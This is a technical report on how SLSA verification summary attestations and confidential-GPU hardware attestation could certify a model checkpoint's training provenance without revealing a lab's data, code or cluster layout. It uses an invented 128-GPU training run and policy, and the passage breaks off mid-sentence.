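# SLSA verification summary attestations: vouching for AI training provenance without disclosing the evidence

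## What a verification summary is and what training evidence it stands in for

A verification summary attestation (VSA) is a signed statement in which a verifier says it checked a piece of software or data against a named policy and reports whether the check succeeded. People who trust the verifier can act on the statement without seeing the records behind it. The format is part of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), a set of guidelines for protecting software against tampering on its way from source code to user. An industry community develops SLSA within the Open Source Security Foundation.

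AI training raises the kind of problem that VSAs address. A lab accumulates evidence of how it trained a model, including reports signed by the hardware, records of the code and data used, and logs of every interruption. A customer who builds a product on the model may want to know that the weights it received (the numbers that make up a trained model) came from the training run the lab described. A regulator may want to know the same about a model its rules cover. The lab could show this by handing over the evidence, but most labs would refuse because doing so would expose their data, training code and cluster layout.

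Repeating a training run is not a practical way to verify it. The SLSA community considered independent rebuilding as a check on ordinary closed-source software but did not require it. The software's owner would have to either give its source code to several outsiders, which is often unacceptable, or pay for several independent rebuilders in-house. For a large model, each rebuilder would also need the training data and weeks on a computing cluster.

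### An invented training run

This example and its figures are invented. A lab trains one model for 30 days on 128 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, housed in 16 servers (nodes) of eight GPUs each. The run stops and restarts three times, which divides it into four segments. Each segment after the first starts from a checkpoint, a set of weights saved by the previous segment. The lab ships the final checkpoint. An outside verifier sees all the evidence, while a customer and a regulator receive only a verification summary attestation (VSA).

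Even this modest run produces a lot of evidence. If every GPU produces a report on itself each time its node starts a segment, the lab gets 512 GPU reports. The nodes' main processors add 64 more, one per node for each segment. Someone has to check all of these reports and then connect them with the records of what the cluster did for up to 92,160 GPU-hours. Even if the lab were willing to share the evidence, the customer may lack both the staff and the reference data to do this.

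### Digests, signatures and statements

A statement about a checkpoint must identify it exactly. It can do this with a cryptographic digest, a short string that a public algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from a file's contents. Anyone with the file can compute the same string. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest. Large checkpoints usually consist of many files, and a statement can list a digest for each.

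A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

Software publishers can sign a digest directly, but the SLSA specification notes that a bare signature carries only one bit of information. The signer and recipient must agree beforehand on what that bit means, such as "we made this" or "this is fit for use", and each additional meaning requires another set of keys. An attestation states the meaning explicitly, so the signature shows only who made the claim.

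An attestation has three layers. The outermost is the envelope, which holds the message and the signature; SLSA recommends a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). Inside it is a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for securing software supply chains. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* describes how the statement binds the attestation to a subject, meaning the artifacts and their digests, and gives a predicate type, an identifier that the reader's software uses to interpret the predicate. The predicate is the innermost layer and contains the claim itself.

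In plain English, a VSA for the invented run would read roughly, "This is a verification summary (predicate type) for the checkpoint with this digest (subject). We checked the checkpoint against this training policy, and it passed (predicate)." The envelope would carry the verifier's signature.

### Provenance, tracks and levels

In SLSA, provenance is a signed record of the inputs, process, and platform used to produce an artifact. SLSA models production as a build, in which a platform turns input artifacts into output artifacts. This framework comes from compiling software, but the SLSA specification defines an artifact as any immutable blob of data, so a checkpoint qualifies and a training run can count as a build.

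SLSA does not spell out this mapping, but it is fairly natural. The platform would be the lab's cluster and the software that schedules jobs on it. The "external parameters" would be the settings the researchers used to launch the run. The "resolved dependencies" would be the training data, the code and the software image on each node. The record can also contain start and finish times and pointers to logs.

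A lab has obvious reasons to keep such a record private. The record has to include the external parameters because verifiers must check them, and at the highest level of SLSA's Build Track it has to include all of them. Even at that level, a complete list of dependencies is only "best effort", so conforming provenance could omit a dataset that the training script downloads halfway through the run. A verifier who intends to vouch for the training data will have to ask the lab for more than SLSA requires.

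SLSA grades security practices by track and level. Each track covers one aspect of the supply chain, and higher levels within a track give stronger guarantees. The Build Track runs from Level 0, which guarantees nothing, to Level 3, which requires a hardened build platform. The Source Track covers how an organization writes, reviews and manages its source code. SLSA (2025) lists a Build Environment Track and a Dependency Track as in development. None of these tracks is specific to model training. A level applies to one artifact and not to its inputs, so a checkpoint could reach Build Level 3 even if it was trained on a dataset of unknown origin.

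### The purposes of a VSA

Under version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, VSAs let software consumers leave "complex policy decisions" to a party they trust and rely on its verdict without access to the underlying attestations. They also let a producer keep its build pipeline secret and still show that somebody has verified the result. The specification's examples of such secrets are the identity of a supplier, which a company may have to protect for legal reasons, and the presence of a security patch that is still under embargo. The specification also advises producers of closed-source code for outside customers to consider VSAs as a sanitized summary of their provenance.

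Both purposes apply to the invented run. The customer needs delegation because there are several hundred hardware reports to check, and the lab needs confidentiality because of what its provenance contains. SLSA's examples involve withholding only a supplier's name or a single patch, but the lab would withhold nearly everything, and a customer can learn little about where the weights came from by inspecting them. The customer therefore has to rely on the verifier far more than in the cases SLSA describes.

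Existing uses of VSAs concern ordinary software. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations*, a documentation page for the company's Macaron verification tool, lists delegated verification among the uses of a VSA. It also notes that storing a VSA avoids repeating a full check, which can be resource-intensive. Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* documents the same format for the company's Provenance Governor. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a VSA for a model trained on confidential GPUs. Any such use has to combine specifications written for other purposes.

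Changes to the format have made this combination easier. SLSA described both purposes in version 0.1, which allowed only a fixed list of results and had no field for the attestations behind the verdict. Version 0.2 added that field and another for the artifact's location. Version 1.0, which SLSA (2023) announced in April of that year as its first stable release, allowed other result values, so a VSA could make claims about something other than SLSA levels. Version 1.1, which SLSA (2025) released in April, added optional details about the verifier's tools, a recommendation to identify the policy by digest, and a procedure for checking a VSA. Version 1.2 followed in November 2025 with the Source Track and rules for naming levels on new tracks.

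### What a confidential GPU signs

Hardware makers also use the word "attestation", but for remote attestation, in which a machine produces signed evidence of its own state for a distant party to check. The SLSA specification warns readers not to confuse this with software attestation, though the invented run needs both.

A lab that owns its cluster can also control the key that signs its provenance, so it could sign a false record if it were willing to lie about its training. SLSA offers no remedy against a malicious producer of closed-source software, and does not claim to. This matters a great deal to a regulator, who may well be concerned about the lab's honesty. A confidential GPU helps because it signs its reports with a key that the lab does not have.

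Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it, even from whoever operates the machine. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU that supports it during manufacture and never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host system. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its identity and the state of its firmware.

The GPU works alongside a confidential virtual machine on the node's CPU, which uses AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX to shield the virtual machine's memory from the rest of the host. The CPU signs its own report, which includes measurements (digests of the software the virtual machine started with). NVIDIA's attestation service compares the GPU and CPU reports with reference values, the known-good measurements for the hardware and firmware. If everything matches, the owner of a secret, such as the decryption key for a dataset or model, can safely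 release it into the virtual machine.

This evidence was not designed to document training, and it has gaps. NVIDIA describes the procedure for inference (running a finished model) and treats attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. A passing report shows which firmware and virtual machine a node started with, but not what data the node later read or what files it wrote. NVIDIA also describes encrypted links among up to eight GPUs, which covers only one node of the hypothetical cluster. The lab has sixteen nodes, and the traffic between them needs its own protection and evidence.

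To connect the hardware reports with the checkpoint, the lab has to extend the chain upwards. *RFC 9334*, an informational document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023, describes a general method for this called "layered attestation". Each layer of a machine measures the next before starting it. The firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure an application, which in the invented run would be the training program. Measurement shows which program started, but the lab still needs training provenance and logs to show what the program read and wrote.

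### Two layers of appraisal

*RFC 9334* also supplies the standard names for the roles involved. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence by comparing it with reference values and applying a policy, then issues an attestation result. The relying party applies its own policy to the result and decides what to do. One organization can hold several of these roles at once.

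The sequence occurs twice for a checkpoint. In the hardware layer, NVIDIA's service acts as the RFC's verifier and appraises reports from the nodes. In the training layer, the outside verifier appraises those results together with the lab's provenance and logs, then issues the VSA. In this report, "verifier" on its own means the party that issues the VSA, and "hardware attestation service" means a service such as NVIDIA's.

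| | Hardware layer | Training layer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | GPU and CPU reports from each node | Attestation results, training provenance, logs |
| Who appraises it | Hardware attestation service | Outside verifier |
| Output | Attestation result | VSA for the checkpoint |
| Who relies on it | Outside verifier | Customer and regulator |

The RFC allows this kind of stacking. Its example is a composite device, such as a large router with many slots. A verifier inside the device appraises the slots and passes its results to an outside verifier, which acts as the first verifier's relying party. The parallel with training is imperfect because NVIDIA's service is not part of the lab's cluster, and the final output is about a file, while the RFC is about the state of machines. But it helps show what the outside verifier has to check itself. All 64 node start-ups in the invented run could pass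 the hardware check while the lab's provenance lists the wrong dataset or describes a different checkpoint. No hardware attestation service would catch these errors, because these services don't receive the provenance.

A VSA fits what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, in which the attester takes its evidence to the verifier, receives a result, and presents that result to as many relying parties as it likes. Here, the lab obtains a VSA for its checkpoint and shows it to both the customer and the regulator. In Birkholz and colleagues' background-check model, the attester instead gives its evidence to the relying party, who forwards it to a verifier. This may reveal the evidence to the relying party, which the lab wants to avoid.

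The verifier still sees the evidence. An attester must trust whoever receives its evidence not to pass on sensitive material, and the RFC suggests that the attester may first ask the verifier to authenticate itself, or even to undergo remote attestation. A VSA therefore limits the lab's disclosure to one outsider whose identity is known.

The VSA gives the verifier's finding to the relying parties, here the customer and the regulator, but each must still decide which verifiers and policies to accept. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. The customer and the regulator may well decide differently about the same checkpoint. A customer might accept a verifier that the lab selected and paid, while a regulator might insist on appointing one itself.

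## Deciding what the summary should claim

The customer and the regulator want to know whether the checkpoint came out of the run the lab described, even if the lab has a reason to lie. The obvious claim for the verifier to make is that the checkpoint reached SLSA Build Level 3, because the label is short and public, and software-security teams may already know it. But Build Level 3 mostly concerns whether somebody other than the lab's own administrators could have tampered with the run or forged its record.

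### What the Build levels cover

SLSA divides a build platform's users into tenants, who submit jobs and may be hostile, and administrators, who run the platform and could tamper with it. On the lab's cluster, the researchers are the tenants and the infrastructure team are the administrators. Each SLSA level makes it harder for a tenant or an outsider to forge provenance.

| Level | Main requirement | What forging the provenance takes | On the lab's cluster |
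|---|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | Almost nothing | The scheduler writes a record of each training job |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one | The cluster's control software signs the record, so a researcher cannot simply edit it |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from them | A vulnerability that most attackers could not exploit | A training script cannot reach the key or interfere with another job |

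SLSA defines a platform to include all the hardware, software, people and organizations that must be trustworthy for the build to run faithfully. When a lab trains on its own cluster, the lab is one of those organizations. SLSA warns that Level 3 does not cover a compromise of the platform itself, such as by a malicious insider. A lab at Level 3 would have good protection against a rogue researcher, which also benefits the customer, since a sabotaged model would hurt them both. But the lab's management could still tell its administrators to sign a false record.

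SLSA explicitly excludes organizations that intentionally produce malicious software from what it covers, and gives the example of SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious. Publishing the source code would at least give outsiders a chance to discover such behavior, but they don't have that chance when a model is trained with private code on private data.

The level can also depend on the lab's own assessment of its build platform. Under SLSA, somebody should certify each build platform regularly, but in SLSA's example of a small software team, the people who built the platform certify it themselves. An outside verifier doesn't have to accept this self-certification, since it keeps its own list of platforms and the highest level at which it trusts each one.

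Even with an honest infrastructure team, Level 3 leaves gaps for training. It ensures only that a "well-intentioned build" runs securely, so a training job may send some of its work to machines outside the platform and still qualify. SLSA also lets the tenant supply the output's digest, even at Level 3. This adds little risk in ordinary software, because a build script could already copy an existing file into its output. With a checkpoint, however, a researcher could complete a genuine 30-day run and then record the digest of a model trained elsewhere.

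The restarts cause another problem. If the lab treats each of its four segments as a separate build, the final checkpoint's level covers only the last segment, and the checkpoint that segment loaded counts as a dependency. The verifier could use the VSA format's optional `dependencyLevels` field to report that the three earlier checkpoints also reached Level 3, but the field holds only counts, so it would not show that each segment continued from the one before it.

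### Choosing a value

The verifier makes its claim in `verifiedLevels`, a required list. For an artifact that passed, the list can contain standard levels, a marker that the verifier did not evaluate the level, verified properties defined by SLSA, and custom values.

A standard level such as `SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3` has a public definition, so nobody needs to negotiate its meaning. In an example from SLSA (2025), a VSA records that one commit in the sigstore-js repository met Source Level 3. A reader who has never dealt with the verifier can look up what that level requires. In the invented run, the verifier could include a Build level if it had also assessed the lab's platform. But if that level were the only entry, the customer would learn nothing about the hardware evidence, which is the main reason for hiring an outside verifier.

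A verifier that uses `SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED` makes no claim about the level. SLSA gives the example of a consumer who delegates the whole decision to the verifier, and compares this to traditional code signing. This option is honest, but it has the weakness of a bare signature, because its meaning depends on what the parties have agreed elsewhere. The VSA would still name its policy, but the steps that SLSA requires for checking a VSA include `verifiedLevels` and leave out the policy field. A customer who performed only those steps would also accept a VSA that the same verifier had issued for the checkpoint under a much weaker policy.

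Verified properties cover controls that do not fit neatly into a level. SLSA defines two of them in version 1.2:

- `SLSA_SOURCE_TWO_PARTY_REVIEWED` means that two trusted people reviewed the source code associated with the artifact. The verifier could use it for the lab's training code if the lab's review process meets SLSA's requirements.
- `SLSA_BUILD_REPRODUCED` requires provenance from at least two independently operated build platforms that the verifier trusts. The lab would have to train the model twice, on separate clusters, and get identical weights.

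Neither property concerns the hardware on which the lab trained.

That leaves a custom value, which SLSA permits as long as the string does not begin with `SLSA_`. The verifier can therefore name the exact claim it wants to make, and the customer can require that string in a check it already has to perform.

However, a custom string has no meaning of its own. `TRAINED_ON_SECURE_HARDWARE` might mean that all 128 GPUs passed attestation at every start, or that one of them passed on the first day. SLSA reserves only its own prefix, so two verifiers could use the same string for different rules. Before the customer relies on such a value, both sides need a written definition that names the verifier and the policy. The value should also include a version number, or the verifier could change the rules and the customer's software would still accept the same string.

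A custom value is the best choice for the invented run, despite the extra work, because no standard value describes what the verifier will have checked.

### The draft Build Environment Track

A more suitable standard value may exist one day. The Build Track assumes the machines are sound, but SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft, would have platforms check them. It starts from the build image, the template (such as a virtual machine image) from which a platform creates the environment for a build.

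At Level 1, the build image has signed provenance, which helps detect tampering between the image's creation and its use. At Level 2, the host software measures the environment as it starts, and the platform compares the measurements with signed reference values. Anyone relying on Level 2 still has to trust whoever operates the host.

Level 3 adds evidence from trusted hardware, signed with keys that the hardware's manufacturer certifies. This evidence should remain reliable even if an attacker has taken over the host software. According to SLSA, reaching Level 3 in practice requires a confidential virtual machine, which the nodes in the invented run already have. From Level 2 upwards, the platform must produce a signed statement that ties the start-up evidence to the identifier of a particular build. That statement would help a training lab because a hardware report alone does not show which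 job the machine then ran.

Level 3 would still not settle the customer's question, because the draft requires trust in the control plane, the central software that assigns jobs and checks the hardware evidence. In the invented run, the lab owns that software. SLSA allows a platform to have a third-party verifier perform the attestation. But before the customer could stop trusting the control plane entirely, the lab would also have to close any back door from it into the machines, such as remote login, and somebody would have to consider what harm a malicious job request could do.

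The draft also fits large training runs poorly. It places physical attacks out of scope and does not mention GPUs. The lab's run is distributed across 16 nodes, but the draft's section on distributed builds contains only the word "TODO".

More immediately, the Build Environment track is unfinished. In April 2026 it still carried a notice that it could change or disappear at any time. New versions of the specification go through several stages, and publishing a candidate for approval starts a two-week public review (SLSA, 2025). Until SLSA approves the track, the verifier has no approved Build Environment level to claim. It also cannot invent one, because custom values may not use the `SLSA_` prefix.

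### VSA or SVR

The draft allows the kind of secrecy the lab wants. A producer that cannot disclose a build image's full provenance must instead distribute a signed statement about it. The working draft of February 2026 required that statement to be a VSA. A proposed revision of SLSA's *Build Environment track*, in preview by April, calls instead for a Simple Verification Result (SVR), an in-toto statement type for reporting verified properties that need not be SLSA levels.

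The provision would apply to the software image on the lab's nodes, not to the checkpoint. But the proposed revision also suggests a way to use the two formats together. It suggests using SVRs to record the results of checking a build environment before a job starts, and at Level 3 the platform would include those SVRs in the build's provenance. The lab's provenance could then contain SVRs about its nodes, and the outside verifier could read them before issuing a VSA for the checkpoint.

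The verifier might instead use an SVR for the checkpoint as well. That would avoid putting the training claim, which is not a SLSA level, in a field called `verifiedLevels`. But the VSA specification already requires a policy, an explicit pass or fail, and a URI for the artifact, and it comes with a checking procedure. The policy field is especially important because a custom claim means nothing without its rules. For the invented run, a VSA with a custom value seems safer.

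Another option is a new in-toto predicate type designed for training, which could have separate fields for segments, datasets and hardware. In-toto accepts proposals for new predicate types, and its maintainers vet a set of them for common uses. Customers would need software that could read the new type, whereas a VSA with a custom value fits a format that tools such as Oracle's and Gradle's already produce.

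### Six rules for the invented run

The policy below is also invented. A run passes only if its evidence satisfies every rule.

| Rule | What the evidence must show | What the rule is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every node attested | The CPU and all eight GPUs of each of the 16 nodes passed attestation at the start of each of the four segments | Training on nodes whose hardware and start-up state nobody checked |
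| 2. Approved software image | The measured virtual machine and training program match an image the verifier has approved | A modified program that keeps false logs |
| 3. No revoked firmware | No CPU or GPU used firmware that its maker had revoked by the time of the appraisal | Relying on reports from hardware with a known flaw |
| 4. Declared dataset digest | The training program read only data that matched digests the lab had declared before the run | Adding or swapping data without saying so |
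| 5. Unbroken chain between segments | The first segment began with newly initialized weights, and each later one loaded the checkpoint whose digest the previous segment had recorded | Bringing in a model trained elsewhere during a restart |
| 6. Checkpoint digest recorded inside the protected environment | The training program computed the final checkpoint's digest inside the confidential virtual machine, before the file left it | Attaching the records of a genuine run to different weights |

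The custom value for passing is `EXAMPLE_ATTESTED_TRAINING_V1`, which is defined as "The named verifier found that the checkpoint with this digest satisfied all six rules in version 1 of the named policy." Changing any rule would require a new value ending in `V2`.

Several of these rules go beyond Build Level 3. Rule 4 requires a complete account of the training data, while SLSA requires only a best effort on dependencies. Rule 5 connects the segments, which would get separate SLSA levels if the lab treated them as separate builds. Rule 6 removes the output digest from the researchers' control.

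Rules 4, 5 and 6 depend on rule 2, because the training program has to report what it read and wrote. "Approved" therefore needs to mean that a competent person has read the code. That person should confirm that the program checks the digest of its data before using it, that it cannot load weights from an undeclared source, and that the checkpoint it saves contains the weights it just trained. If the verifier approves whatever image the lab submits, a dishonest lab could submit one that breaks the other rules and reports that it followed them.

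Rule 4 commits the lab to particular files but doesn't describe them. A lab could declare a dataset full of pirated books and pass. The declaration would still be useful in a later dispute, because the lab could not pass off a cleaned-up dataset as the one it had used. A customer or regulator who cares about the contents needs another rule, perhaps one requiring the verifier to inspect the data or compare it with a list of prohibited sources.

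The claim also covers only the exact weights that rule 6 identifies. If the lab fine-tunes the model or compresses it to make it cheaper to run, the resulting file has a different digest and the VSA does not apply to it. Labs commonly do both before release. The customer should make sure the policy covers the file it will receive, which might mean treating fine-tuning and compression as further segments under the same rules.

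### Publishing the policy

In SLSA's model, the producer of a software package writes these rules by setting the expectations that the package's provenance must meet. This makes sense when the threat is an outsider trying to slip unofficial code into the package, since the producer knows what the official version should look like. But if the lab's honesty is in doubt, it should not write its own rules. The verifier or the regulator could write them, and the lab could supply details such as the dataset digests.

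A VSA must identify its policy with a URI and should also include the policy's digest. SLSA does not require that everyone who receives the VSA be able to read the policy, so a VSA whose URI leads to a confidential document still conforms.

The lab would have some reason to prefer this. A full policy for the invented run contains the digests of the approved images and the datasets. A digest does not normally reveal a file's contents, but competitors could compute the digests of public datasets and look for matches to learn which ones the lab used. The list of images would also show how many versions of its software the lab ran.

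The lab might also argue, much less convincingly, that published rules help cheats find loopholes. The lab is the party under examination and probably has to know the rules to comply with them, so a confidential policy would hide any loopholes from the customer but not from the lab.

Keeping the policy confidential is a serious drawback, because a relying party that cannot read it cannot know what "passed" means. The policy might require all 512 GPU reports or only one. A digest of the policy would let the customer confirm that two VSAs used the same one, and it might help an auditor identify the right document years later, but it would not reveal the rules. The customer would have to trust the verifier's judgment completely, and the custom value would be no more informative than `SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED`.

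In a similar case, SLSA says that a monitor, a service that checks provenance for a set of packages and publishes the results, should also publish the expectations it applies. In a walkthrough from SLSA (2025), a policy-checking tool called AMPEL loads its policy from a file in a GitHub repository, checks a software image against it, and then generates a VSA. By contrast, the VSA that Gradle documents certifies a check against a Policy Scan in the company's own product, so a reader has to find out what that scan contained.

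The best policy for the invented run would probably have two parts. The public part would contain the six rules, the definition of the custom value, and the standard for approving an image, while a private annex would contain the image and dataset digests. The customer could then read that the lab had to declare its data before training, without learning which data it declared.

The public part should include a digest of the annex so that nobody can replace the annex later without being detected. The annex should also contain a long random string. Without one, a competitor could guess the contents of a short annex and check the guess against the digest.

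The customer would still have to trust the verifier to fill in the annex properly. A careless or dishonest verifier could approve an image designed to cheat, and the public rules would look the same. A regulator could reduce this risk by insisting on reading the annex, which would reveal far less than the lab's full training records.

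## Appraising the confidential-GPU evidence behind a checkpoint

Before the verifier can put `EXAMPLE_ATTESTED_TRAINING_V1` in a VSA, it must appraise evidence from 16 nodes that each started four times. Chip makers offer services that check whether a node had genuine hardware in a known state when it started. Connecting those nodes to one set of weights is harder, because it depends on software that the lab runs inside the protected environment.

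Suppose the invented lab's nodes have Intel CPUs with TDX, and each node runs one confidential virtual machine with all eight GPUs attached.

### Checking one node

The verifier first sends the node a nonce, an unpredictable random value. The signed reports must contain the nonce or a digest computed from it, which shows that the hardware produced the reports after the verifier sent the nonce. Without a fresh nonce for each start, the lab could collect one clean set of reports on the first day, alter its machines, and submit the same reports for the other three segments.

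Software in the virtual machine then asks each GPU for its certificates and a report. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, explains that the GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives by combining its fused secret with measurements of some of its firmware. The GPU uses a separate identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, so anyone can trace a report to a particular chip, and from the chip to NVIDIA. The report contains firmware measurements and details that identify the driver and firmware versions. In the exchange that *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for NVIDIA's earlier Hopper GPUs, the report also contains the nonce.

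The CPU's report, which Intel calls a quote, contains the virtual machine's launch measurement and four registers to which software can add measurements as it runs. It also has a 64-byte field that the software can fill with any data, and this field can later be used to link the hardware to the training.

A hardware attestation service checks these reports, which for the GPUs is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). NRAS verifies each report's signature and certificates and queries another NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then fetches reference values for the driver and firmware and compares them with the report's measurements.

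NRAS returns its verdict as a set of signed tokens. NVIDIA explains that a main token gives the overall result and a separate token for each device gives the details. The main token contains a digest of each device's claims, so nobody can swap in another GPU's claims.

The verifier should read both. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines 31 claims for each GPU in version 3 of the format, including its unique identity, its driver version, whether its debugging facilities were off, and whether its report contained the right nonce. Some of these require a policy decision. For example, the token carries a warning if NVIDIA revoked a certificate with the reason "CERT_HOLD", which normally means a temporary suspension, and the verifier's policy has to state whether such a GPU passes. At least one definition also seems out of date. NVIDIA says the architecture check is true for Ampere or Hopper GPUs, but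 a sample token from Intel shows it as true for the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the lab's B200s.

When the lab uses the service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs it checks. NVIDIA would therefore learn which GPUs the lab used and roughly when they started, but nothing about the data or the model.

### Combining the CPU and GPU results

The verifier needs both a CPU result and a GPU result, and must confirm that they came from the same node. Intel (2026) offers a combined check through its hardware attestation service, Intel Trust Authority. Software on the node collects the CPU quote and the GPU reports and submits them together. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NRAS. It then verifies the signature on NVIDIA's reply and embeds the reply in its own token.

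One request can cover up to eight GPUs, the number in one of the lab's nodes. Intel lists the B200 as a supported GPU. Intel calls the combined check the preferred method because a GPU depends on the CPU's protected environment to manage the data that reaches it.

If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel returns an error instead of a token, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Intel recommends that customers build in retries. Intel can also run NVIDIA's checks on a local component, but that component still fetches reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

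Receiving a token does not mean that the node passed. Intel's sample combined token has a positive overall result for the GPUs, but it lists the CPU platform's security status as "OutOfDate", along with six Intel security advisories. Rule 3 of the invented policy forbids revoked firmware, and out-of-date firmware is not necessarily revoked. The verifier would have to read the advisories and decide, unless the policy set a minimum version.

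Intel's example policies have another gap. They check every GPU listed in the token but not how many are listed, so a node with eight GPUs could submit reports from seven and pass. The verifier should confirm that each node reports eight GPUs and that each segment includes 128 different GPU identities. Otherwise the lab could attest one good node sixteen times and train on fifteen other unchecked nodes.

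Intel's sample token is valid for only five minutes, which suits a service deciding whether to release a decryption key, but the outside verifier may not issue its VSA until a month after the first segment started. The verifier should therefore collect and archive each result as the node starts, and judge the result by its time of issue. Rule 3 needs a second check at the end, because a token from the first day reflects only the revocations known that day. The verifier can take the driver and firmware versions from the archived claims and look them up again before it signs.

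### A draft format for combined results

Each hardware attestation service currently has its own format, which makes it harder for a verifier to apply one policy to different clusters. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a common format for nodes that combine TDX with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. They wrote the draft for machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

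The draft's most useful feature for the outside verifier is that it separates what the node reported from what the service concluded. Claims in `ear_evidence_claims` come from the node's evidence, and the service copies them without judging them. Claims in `ear_verifier_claims` come from the service itself. ("Verifier" in that name means the hardware attestation service.)

| Part of the node | Copied from the evidence | Added by the service |
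|---|---|---|
| CPU | Measurements of the virtual machine, the four registers, the 64-byte field | Whether the platform's security version is current, and any relevant Intel advisories |
| Virtual machine | Operating system version, secure-boot setting, data supplied by software inside the machine | Whether the machine meets a Microsoft baseline |
| GPU | Manufacturer and model | Results of the signature, certificate, nonce and reference-value checks |

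If the lab's software included a dataset's name in the data it supplied, the service would copy the name into a signed token. The signature would show that the virtual machine had supplied the name, but nobody would have checked that the lab used the dataset. The service also copies the virtual machine's measurement. It can confirm that a genuine CPU reported the measurement, but the outside verifier still has to compare the measurement with the images it approved under rule 2.

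The format also has an overall status for the node and an optional claim, `ear_all_submods_bound`, indicating whether the CPU, virtual machine and GPUs are provably connected to one another. The verifier should require this claim to be present and "true", since a dishonest lab might otherwise pair a quote from one machine with reports from GPUs in another. It should also check the details behind the overall status, because in the draft's own sample the CPU has the status "affirming" even though its security version is "OutOfDate".

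The draft *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) connects components earlier, before any service appraises their evidence. One lead component signs a token containing digests of the other devices' evidence.

Kostal and colleagues make two assumptions that are awkward for training: that a node's components stay fixed after deployment, and that its GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. But eight GPUs training one model have to exchange data constantly. Blackwell systems can protect that exchange by encrypting NVLink traffic in confidential mode, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A result in the draft's format would not show that this protection was on, so the verifier would need separate evidence of it. NVIDIA's tokens may help, because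 they can cover switches as well as GPUs.

The proposal is also at an early stage. The latest version appears to be 02, dated 19 July 2026, which expires on 20 January 2027. The Internet Engineering Task Force's page for the previous version lists it as an individual draft with no assigned route to becoming an RFC. Version 02 renamed a group of claims about the virtual machine, so anyone who builds a verifier for the format now should expect to rewrite its software.

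### Connecting the hardware to a checkpoint

Even a perfect set of attestation results shows only how the machines started. To connect those results to a checkpoint, the approved software has to record what it read and wrote, and the hardware has to attest to that record.

*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) does this on a single machine by training a model inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected region of memory that holds one application. The enclave's measurement covers the training script and its software libraries. The script computes the dataset's digest as it loads the dataset into memory, so nobody can swap the file between the check and its use. After training, the system produces a statement that lists digests of the model, its architecture and the dataset, and puts a digest of this statement in the quote. Anyone who checks the quote learns that a known program,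 running on genuine hardware, produced this model from this data.

This adds very little time. Duddu and colleagues trained six small models, and the largest overhead was 0.32%, for a model that took 11 seconds to train. For a model with 14.7 million parameters that took almost 11 hours to train, the extra work took 1.4 seconds. These figures leave out any time added by the enclave itself, because the comparison runs also used one.

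The experiments differ greatly from the invented run. All the models were trained on a CPU, and support for NVIDIA's H100 was only planned. The datasets were no larger than 100 MB, and the time needed to compute a digest grows with the amount of data. The system processed about 90 to 510 MB per second, so a single machine would need between 5 and 31 hours for a 10-terabyte dataset. That would be tolerable in a 30-day run, especially if the 16 nodes divided the work.

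Large training runs also tend to read their data in random order, which makes an ordinary digest harder to use. *PAL*M* (2026), which combines TDX with NVIDIA's H100, uses multiset hashes instead. A multiset hash is the same whatever order the training program reads the records in, and the program can update it one record at a time. The program can thus keep a running digest of the data it reads, even if the lab controls the storage.

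Hashing the model itself on the CPU can be slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a model with 1.6 billion parameters could take up to 26 seconds, so one a hundred times larger might take 43 minutes. Sentry instead computes digests in GPU memory, up to 269 times faster than its CPU baseline. The invented lab has only four checkpoints to record in 30 days, so it could use CPU hashing. That may even be preferable, because the customer must be able to recompute the digest in the VSA from the files it receives, and Sentry's faster constructions do not produce an ordinary SHA-256 file digest.

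The lab also needs to link each segment to the next, and *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) offers a suitable design. It computes a digest of every dataset and model that enters or leaves a stage of the model's development. It runs the stage inside a protected environment, such as a TDX virtual machine, then signs a record with a key created in that environment. Each record includes the digests of its inputs' records, so a verifier can follow the chain back from the finished model. The records go into an append-only log, which could help with rule 4 by showing that the lab declared its dataset before the run began.

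The prototype slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests, when Spoczynski and colleagues used it while fine-tuning the language models BERT and BGE reranker. If the same figure held for the invented run, training would take at most two and a half days longer. Generating the records caused most of the slowdown, and the lab could probably reduce it by recording only the start and end of each segment.

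The lab also needs wider coverage of GPU attestation and support for training across several nodes, both of which Spoczynski and colleagues leave to future work on Atlas. Their prototype relies on a separate component that monitors the training job and writes the records. In the invented run, the approved image would have to include that component, and the training program would have to be unable to read data without the component detecting it.

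### Binding the records to the results

The start-up quote cannot contain the digest of the final checkpoint, because the checkpoint does not exist yet. The lab could request a second quote at the end of each segment, as in Laminator, or it could use a signing key, as in Atlas. The invented lab uses a key:

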